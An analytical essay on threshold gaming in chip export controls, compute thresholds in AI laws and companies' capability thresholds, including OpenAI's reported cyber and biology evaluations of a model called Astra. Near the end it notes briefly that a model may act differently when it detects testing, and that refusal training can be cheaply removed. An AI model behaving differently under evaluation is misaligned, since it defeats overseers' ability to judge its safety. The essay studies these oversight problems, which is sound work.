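Both limits closely matched the A100, then Nvidia's main data center chip. Nvidia also had early notice of them. It disclosed in an August 2022 securities filing that the government had told it to get licenses for the A100, its successor, the H100, and any future chip roughly equal to the A100 in both processing and link speed.

Nvidia's answer was the A800, which went into production in the third quarter of that year. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews (2022), that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. That second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach the limits, so a lock that customers could undo would not have been enough. A version of the H100 for China, the H800, followed in 2023.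 Nvidia's specifications for the four chips give these figures:

| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Link speed in GB/s (limit 600) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 |

The H800 scored more than three times the processing limit, but its slower links kept it legal. The A800's other main specifications were identical or nearly identical to the A100's, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports To China*. Nvidia could have set the A800's link speed closer to the limit, and HotHardware wondered whether the company had left room to sell a version with 500-gigabyte-per-second links the following year.

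Slower links between chips may slow training only slightly. If each step of training takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 of exchanging data, cutting the link speed by a third lengthens the exchange to 30 milliseconds and the whole step by only 10 percent. Engineers who can get the chips to exchange data while calculating may avoid almost all of that delay.

### Why the bureau began dividing by area

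In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test and required a license for any chip that scored 4,800 or more, which caught both the A800 and the H800. The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), says the bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), is less specific and cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. A reply to a commenter in the revised rule states that the bureau is keeping the link-speed test, but the new limits do not include it.

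A processing limit alone would have been easy to avoid by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Four chips that each scored 3,950 could together match an H100, and without a limit on link speed, very fast links could connect them. The bureau therefore added a limit on *performance density*, which is a chip's processing score divided by the area of its advanced silicon in square millimeters. Cutting a chip into quarters divides both its score and its area by four, so the density stays the same. The H100, with an area of 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19, and so would each quarter of it.

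Under the 2023 rule, a data center chip that scores at least 1,600 needs a license if its density is 5.92 or more. If the H100 were split into four chips, each would therefore still need a license. A designer could avoid the requirement by dividing the H100 into ten chips that each score just under 1,600, but the buyer would have to connect all ten to do the work of one H100. Splitting a chip does not change its density, so the density limit works without anyone adding up the pieces, unlike the rule for cash deposits.

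The bureau also required sellers to notify it before shipping some chips below these limits to China. It then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. The rule covered data center chips with a score between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centers were exempt if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia soon released the RTX 4090 D, a version of its top gaming card made for China. It scored about 4,700, compared with about 5,300 for the original.

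### The H20 and the importance of memory

The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese data centers under the new rule, also stayed below the warning zone. It scores about 2,370, which is about 99 percent of the 2,400 at which a chip of its area would enter the zone. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the circuitry switched off, so its density is about 2.9, just short of 3.2. A density limit works well against small, efficient chips, but a company that is willing to waste silicon can stay under it.

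The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing power. But the bureau had dropped the limit on link speed and had never set one on memory, so Nvidia could match or exceed the H100 on both. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the standard H100, and can read it at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350.

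Memory speed matters most when a model is answering questions. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 reads in about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. The calculations for one token take the H20 less than half a millisecond, so reading memory takes most of the time and the H20 is faster for a single user.

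The H100 outperforms the H20 when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can then read its memory once for all of them, but each user adds calculation. In this simplified example, calculation becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and at nearly 300 on the H100. Training also requires a lot of calculation for each byte read, so the H20 is much weaker at training.

### A letter, a reversal and a higher limit

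In April 2025 the US government closed this gap without publishing a new threshold. Nvidia disclosed in a filing that officials had told it to get a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The officials said they were concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule let the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a license requirement for that reason by notifying a company individually. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell.

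Three months later the Trump administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia received some licenses in August and reported that officials expected the government to get at least 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said that large orders never came.

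In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau began reviewing applications to export chips case by case, rather than normally refusing them, if the chips had a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. It has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, whose sale to China the government had stopped nine months before the revision.

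The January rule raised the limits but made it harder to design a chip around them. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. Exporters have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and the number they ship to China cannot exceed half of what they have shipped to American customers. The A800 and H20 were made for China and had no American sales, so this cap would allow no exports of either. An independent American laboratory also has to choose and test a sample of each shipment. In 2022 the bureau had relied on the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

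Few H200s seem to have reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that exports were low even though the bureau had approved sales. American reluctance does not seem to be the main reason, since Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

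China also controls imports of AI chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licenses. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. The company assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

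The bureau's latest rule concerns where chips go and who controls them. It restricts sales to overseas data centers and requires sellers to check whether a customer has owners in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

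### What Chinese developers did with the permitted chips

The best evidence that the permitted chips mattered comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. V3 was among the strongest openly available models of its time, and DeepSeek built on it to make R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

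DeepSeek's engineers also reported that they coped with the slower links by having the chips exchange data while calculating and by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. This took skilled work and some computing power, but it supports the bureau's finding that limiting link speed did little to prevent training.

DeepSeek might have managed without the H800, since it also owned A100s bought before the controls. A single successful model cannot show how much further Chinese companies would have got with unlimited H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, so the controls were apparently holding it back even though it had H800s.

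Most of the evidence that the H20 was useful comes from its sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter ending in April 2025, before the license requirement stopped shipments. Companies do not spend that much on chips they cannot use, but sales figures do not show how many of the chips were used to train models and how many to run them, or what buyers would have done without the H20.

### Compliance or evasion

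Fortune (2023) described the A800 and H800 as Nvidia's flagship chips with a "clever tweak" and a "fresh label" for the Chinese market. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the 2023 revision would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions", and the Bureau of Industry and Security described the density limit as a way to prevent "technical workarounds". That December, Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to fit under a limit so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the H20 did not require a license until April 2025, after she had left office.

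Nvidia's defense is that it did what the government asked. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to restrict only chips that reached both limits, though it could have restricted every chip that reached either. It had also said that it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so selling China weaker chips was arguably part of the policy. When a commenter suggested that companies' own compliance programs made more controls unnecessary, the bureau replied that such programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". It responded to the A800 by rewriting the rule and did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the original.

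Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, went further in May 2025 and called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors. By August 2026 Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James. But China was restricting imports by then, so it is hard to tell how much of that dominance the American limits caused.

The A800 and H800 were lawful, but they were also a clear case of threshold gaming. Nvidia reduced the chips' link speed, which customers could partly do without, and kept all the processing power. If export law banned designing chips to fit under its limits, as banking law bans sizing cash deposits to avoid reporting, Nvidia's statement about the A800 would have been close to an admission of guilt. But such a ban would have brought back the guesswork that published numbers are meant to remove.

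The H20 is a less clear case. Nvidia cut about 85 percent of the H100's processing power, which the 2023 rule was meant to limit, and kept the memory and link speed, which the rule did not cover. The lack of a limit on memory became more important after the rule was written. From late 2024, developers got better answers by having models write out long chains of reasoning before replying, so a model's performance depended more on the chips that run it.

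## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

American export controls limit a chip's speed, whereas AI safety laws set thresholds for a model's *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

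### Why lawmakers count operations

These laws are aimed at models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Nobody can test a model for such abilities until it exists, but developers plan large training runs in advance and know roughly how much computation each will take. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold but under the American one.

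Compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability, because developers have for years made better models by training larger ones on more data. It is expensive, so a compute threshold spares most small developers. If an H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for 2 dollars an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about 140 million dollars, while 10²⁵ operations cost about 14 million dollars.

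Neither number comes from a measured level of danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary, finds no strong technical basis for the definitions. According to the commentary, the Biden administration first used 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, in February 2025.

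### What developers above the line must do

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Because the comparison is with the best models at the time, a model that could not have escaped these duties in 2025 might escape them in 2027.

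California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, developers of such models must publish a transparency report, set up channels for whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is a risk of death or serious injury. Developers are "large" if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally.

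Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, to address opponents' concerns they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust definitions by regulation. But the law's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

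New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The act's original version applied only to models whose computation had cost at least $100 million and to smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs. In March 2026 New York dropped both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois and a bipartisan draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

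### Better algorithms and borrowed knowledge

A developer can't avoid these thresholds just by dividing training into stages. The AI Act requires developers to add up all the computation they use to improve a model before releasing it, and its preamble lists the first large training run, the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning. If these take 8 × 10²⁴, 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original training run.

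Even when all of a model's training compute is added up, a developer can stay below the threshold by training more efficiently. Cleaner data and better model designs keep reducing the computation required for a given level of performance. If the amount halved every year, a developer who needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 could match the result with 1.5 × 10²⁶ in 2025 and 7.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2026 model would be outside SB 53 despite being as capable as the 2024 model. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments, while California would need a new law to change its threshold.

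In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from worked solutions that the teacher needed far more training to produce. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and then generates 2 trillion tokens of answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the answers takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If training the student takes another 5 × 10²⁴, its total under the EU's method is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. The EU's preamble includes the operations used to generate the answers but does not mention the teacher's training, which took over 20 times as many operations as the student's total. SB 53 does not mention either the generation of the answers or the teacher's training.

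A lawmaker might deliberately leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. Many small models learn partly from text that a larger one wrote, and counting the teacher's compute toward each of them would make the law cover models that pose no unusual danger. A student also usually performs worse than its teacher outside the subjects it was trained on. But New York's original rule shows that a law can cover some distilled models without covering every small one, for instance by setting a separate cost threshold for them.

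### More computation for each answer

A developer can also let a model use more computation for each reply. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes out 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the reply takes about 100 times as many operations and is often better. Users can increase the computation further by running many copies and picking the best result.

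None of this adds to training compute, which was a better measure of ability when most models answered immediately. Both laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but not the reasoning it does for customers afterward. Counting that later reasoning would be awkward because the total would depend on what each customer was willing to pay, and the developer would not know it in advance.

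### Building on someone else's model

Many companies start from a model that another company trained, so the laws need rules for who is responsible for the result. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Someone who adapts a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train can therefore use up to 10²⁵ operations, as many as the systemic-risk threshold, without taking on a provider's duties. If the original developer has kept the amount of training computation secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵.

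The one-third rule keeps thousands of businesses that make small adaptations from having to act as AI developers, but it also leaves room for salami tactics. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each adding just under a third of the computation already used to train it. If each compared its work only with the model it received, none would become a provider, even though the total computation would have grown by a factor of about 2.4. A bigger weakness is that harmful changes can require little computation. Removing the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can take far less than 1 percent of the original computation, so the threshold can miss it.

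SB 53 is more lenient toward a company that builds on another company's model. The original training run counts toward the model's total, so an adapted version of a 2 × 10²⁶ model is still a frontier model. But a company is a *frontier developer* only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of its own. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to someone else's frontier model has none of a frontier developer's duties.

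### Designation below the EU line

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its training compute is under 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's scores on capability tests, its size, its training data and how widely people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Designation resembles the suspicious activity report in American banking because both add an official's judgment to a numerical threshold that people can plan to stay under.

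The Commission's power over models below the threshold could cover an efficient model, a distilled one or one that reasons for a long time, whatever the developer's motive. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to report it. The Commission would also have to show that the model was as capable as those above the threshold, which takes tests and time. California has no equivalent power.

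### The avoidance taxonomy

Yew and colleagues give compute a small place in a broader account of what they call "avoision", conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They group the possible strategies by what a company is trying to escape:

- It may try to stay outside the AI Act's scope. The Act covers systems that run on machines with some autonomy, so a company might put a person between the software and the decision and call the output advice. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the danger may be no smaller. Yew and colleagues compare this to seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering seeds with radiation and chemicals instead.
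- It may claim an exemption, such as those for open-source models and scientific research. The precedent they give is Japan's use of a research exemption in the whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.
- It may accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. Staying below 10²⁵ operations belongs here, along with arranging matters so that another company counts as the provider.

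The taxonomy draws mostly on evidence from other industries because little documented avoidance of the Act had been found by 2025. It therefore lists things to watch for and can't be used to estimate how common any of them is.

Yew and colleagues argue that the cost of complying tempts developers to stay below the threshold. They cite estimates of up to 400,000 euros for some systems and models. That is about 3 percent of the 14 million dollars that 10²⁵ operations would cost in the example above, so a developer would be unlikely to make a model much less capable just to save it. But the estimates aren't specific to models with systemic risk, which need more testing, and they leave out what a company could lose by delaying a release or publishing something embarrassing. A developer whose model would slightly exceed the threshold might still reduce its training compute to stay below it.

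### Most Claude models below 10²⁶

McCandlish's disclosure could look like a case of threshold gaming. SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and by December Anthropic was reporting that most of its releases that year were under the threshold, even though Claude models were among the most capable available.

The incentives make gaming less likely. Anthropic sells Claude in the EU, where any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ already faces duties heavier than California's in several respects. Keeping a model just under 10²⁶ would spare the company little more than the California paperwork, and it publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. McCandlish also volunteered the information while Anthropic was arguing for a lower American threshold, which would be strange if the company were deliberately staying under the existing one. Anthropic might still gain from a lower threshold if it hurt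 smaller rivals more, but that would be a reason to lobby rather than to make its models smaller.

More efficient training, distillation and longer reasoning are a simpler explanation, since each saves money or improves the product regardless of the law. If they are the cause, the 10²⁶ threshold is outdated, and Anthropic's models should be spread well below it rather than clustered just under it.

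"Less than 10²⁶" is compatible with either explanation. A model at 2 × 10²⁵ would point to an outgrown threshold, while several at 9.5 × 10²⁵ would raise suspicion of gaming. "Most" is also vague. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, and the smaller ones may make up much of the count, so the statement could be true even if the largest exceeded 10²⁶.

McCandlish's figure for most Claude models is hard to reconcile with press coverage of the same debate. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* associates leading models with about 10²⁷ operations, at least ten times as many. The article gives no source for its number, which may describe only the largest models, or the two figures may count different stages of training. McCandlish was in a much better position to know how much compute Anthropic had used, so his statement deserves more weight for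 Claude, but it does not establish how much other companies used.

A bunching test needs each model's training total, but leading AI developers rarely publish it, and a developer trying to hide threshold gaming would be the least likely to do so. Outsiders have to estimate the total from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the run. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations might appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶, so a cluster just below the threshold would be spread across both sides of it.

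Regulators could get better data, because the AI Act requires developers to record the computation used in training and to give the Commission that documentation on request. With exact totals and dates, officials could at least see whether training totals moved toward a threshold after a legislature announced it. They would still need documents or testimony to learn why, since a dozen models are too few to form a convincing cluster.

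### The dispute over 10²⁵

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal AI safety legislation, citing biological attacks, widespread job losses and the loss of human control. People soon disagreed over a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish's disclosure is the best argument for it. If most of the models a leading company released in a year are below 10²⁶, a federal law with a 10²⁶ threshold would miss much of what it was written to cover. A threshold of 10²⁵ would also match the EU's, so developers that sell in Europe would not need to keep a second count of their training compute.

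David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers. Well-funded companies could absorb those costs more easily, so rules meant for the most advanced systems might strengthen the companies that build them. Sacks has a point about fixed costs, since a safety team that costs 2 million dollars a year is a minor expense for Anthropic but could be a serious one for a company that has spent 14 million dollars on its only large model.

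How serious the problem would be depends on which duties the threshold triggers. SB 53 reserves its most demanding requirements for companies with over $500 million in revenue. If Congress lowered the compute threshold and kept a similar revenue test, a small developer over 10²⁵ would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents but would not need the full framework. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that imposed every duty at 10²⁵ regardless of a company's size.

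The Center for Data Innovation worries that even the current threshold will catch too many models. It cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Both this projection and McCandlish's statement can be true, because more developers can afford a large run as chips get cheaper, while the best developers need fewer operations for the same result. A fixed threshold could then cover many mediocre models and miss some dangerous ones. Lowering it would catch more of the dangerous models but also more of the mediocre ones.

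Lowering the threshold would not fix the problem for long. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a tenfold cut would make up for a little over three years of progress. Some failures also have little to do with where the threshold is set. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack that breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A lower compute threshold would not necessarily have changed that.

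### Tests of the company instead of the model

Another option is to regulate developers according to their size or spending. A company that spends billions on AI research can release an efficient model, a distilled model and one that reasons at length in the same year, and a company-level test would cover all three. Accountants already audit spending and revenue, whereas outsiders can't check how much compute went into training. Lawmakers also wouldn't have to revise the threshold whenever engineers found a better algorithm.

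A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several numerical thresholds for companies, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training with more than 10²⁶ operations. A commission could adjust the training threshold. The initiative separately requires a company to have systems with frontier capabilities, which would exclude large firms that only make simple AI products.

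Company-level tests also have gaps. A small team with an unusually good method could build a dangerous model without much money, and SB 53's revenue test misses a new laboratory that has raised billions but sold nothing. A company could also move its research into a separate firm. SB 53 limits this by including affiliates' revenue, but a research partner under different ownership would not count. Spending is probably a better test than revenue, because it rises while a company builds a model, whereas revenue often arrives only after release.

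The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define the category by models' dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. That definition would be the most closely tied to the harm, but a developer might not know until the end of training whether the law applied to its model, and the developer could influence the test results by how it ran the tests.

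### California's two reviews

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to report by January 1, 2027, and every year after, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. The first two criteria favor a compute threshold. The third counts against one while companies keep their compute totals private, and revenue or spending would be easier to verify.

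A separate review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it by executive order, and the state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review's main recommendations are that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

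The announcement gives no new compute figure, but it refers to "all AI companies." If lawmakers take that phrase literally when defining who is covered, a developer at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would already have some duties, and crossing 10²⁶ would add more. The jump in duties at the threshold would be smaller, so developers would have less reason to stop just below it. Sacks's objection would also apply more strongly, since even the smallest developers would have to meet the baseline. The cap on self-improvement would need a separate measure, because a model that designs its successor may not have taken an unusual amount of computation to train.

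Even under the existing law, the choice of which companies to cover remains open. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list it among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, along with how much detail to require in safety frameworks. The November recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put them into effect, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

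## Capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

The leading AI companies also have their own safety policies, which refer directly to a model's abilities rather than its training compute. Each policy sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. One example is the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The company tests new models to see whether they have reached a threshold.

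An AI company has more control over its capability threshold than a factory in Gujarat had over the pollution limit, since the factory could choose a lenient auditor but not change the limit. The company writes the threshold, runs the test, decides what the result means and may amend the text afterward. It therefore doesn't have to hold back a model to stay below the threshold. It could interpret an unclear result in its own favor, or keep the threshold and weaken what it promised to do once a model reached it.

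### How the frameworks work

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and the current version in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and top management decides whether they are enough.

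The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, tied each level of ability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has a different structure. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's plans for its own safety work, and provides for risk reports and outside review.

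Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company runs tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches one, the company reviews whether its safeguards have made the risk acceptable before releasing the model.

### What counts as "many hardened systems"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or it can take only a general goal, devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets, and carry it out from start to finish.

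The first condition gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened", and it is unclear whether a web browser is a "critical system" in the way a power grid is. These questions mattered in 2026, when OpenAI tested its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system without hints. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release that people use. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of that release. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

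An outside security firm, Irregular, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its attacks worked on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none succeeded against a fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one case Irregular had turned off a browser protection that an attacker would normally have to get past. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, although a company that wanted to avoid that rating could have cited these results and argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many".

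Test scores leave room for judgment too. To decide whether Astra reached the High level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set an indicative threshold for each, based on how well human experts do. Astra refused to answer some of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counts those refusals as correct answers:

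| Test | Threshold (%) | Score (%) | Score with refusals counted as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Published lab protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra passed two thresholds on the unadjusted score and three on the adjusted one. OpenAI used the adjusted score and treated the model as High as a precaution.

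For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests with three new ones in the same report. It set the new thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. Astra scored 0 percent on one of the old tests, where the threshold was 30, and 11 percent on the other, where it was 90. OpenAI therefore didn't need to replace the tests to keep Astra under their thresholds, though replacing a test just as a new model arrives is an obvious way to game a threshold. OpenAI said it dropped the second test because it graded the model's designs against another program's predictions rather than laboratory measurements.

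A model may perform differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a result just under a threshold is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### When companies changed the text

Companies have often amended their frameworks. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026, and the company publishes each version with the changes marked. A company may weaken its policy because it gave way to pressure, or because it learned something and corrected a mistake. If it learned something, it should be able to point to evidence about how dangerous its models are, and some of its amendments should make the policy stricter. If it gave way, the changes should mostly loosen the policy and come shortly before a model would have triggered the old rule, with rivals or cost given as the reason.

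OpenAI's April 2025 revision fits both explanations in part. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI was close to needing the first change. In February 2025 it had said that its models were nearly able to help novices make known biological threats, which would have crossed the High threshold.

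The first change was smaller than it sounds, however. OpenAI's 2023 framework already based release decisions on a model's risk with safeguards in place, so a model with a dangerous ability could pass if its safeguards were good enough (OpenAI, 2023). The clause about rivals is a clearer concession to competition, though OpenAI attached conditions to it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before relaxing its requirements, the company would have to announce the adjustment and confirm, by its own assessment, that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

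The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. OpenAI had rated recent models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the point that would have blocked a release under the old rule. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it could handle the problem through its terms of service and monitoring. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI did not cite evidence that persuasive models were less dangerous than it had thought, so this looks more like a decision to narrow the policy than a correction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for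 AI developers covers the same four risks, so outside rules probably led OpenAI to return to the subject.

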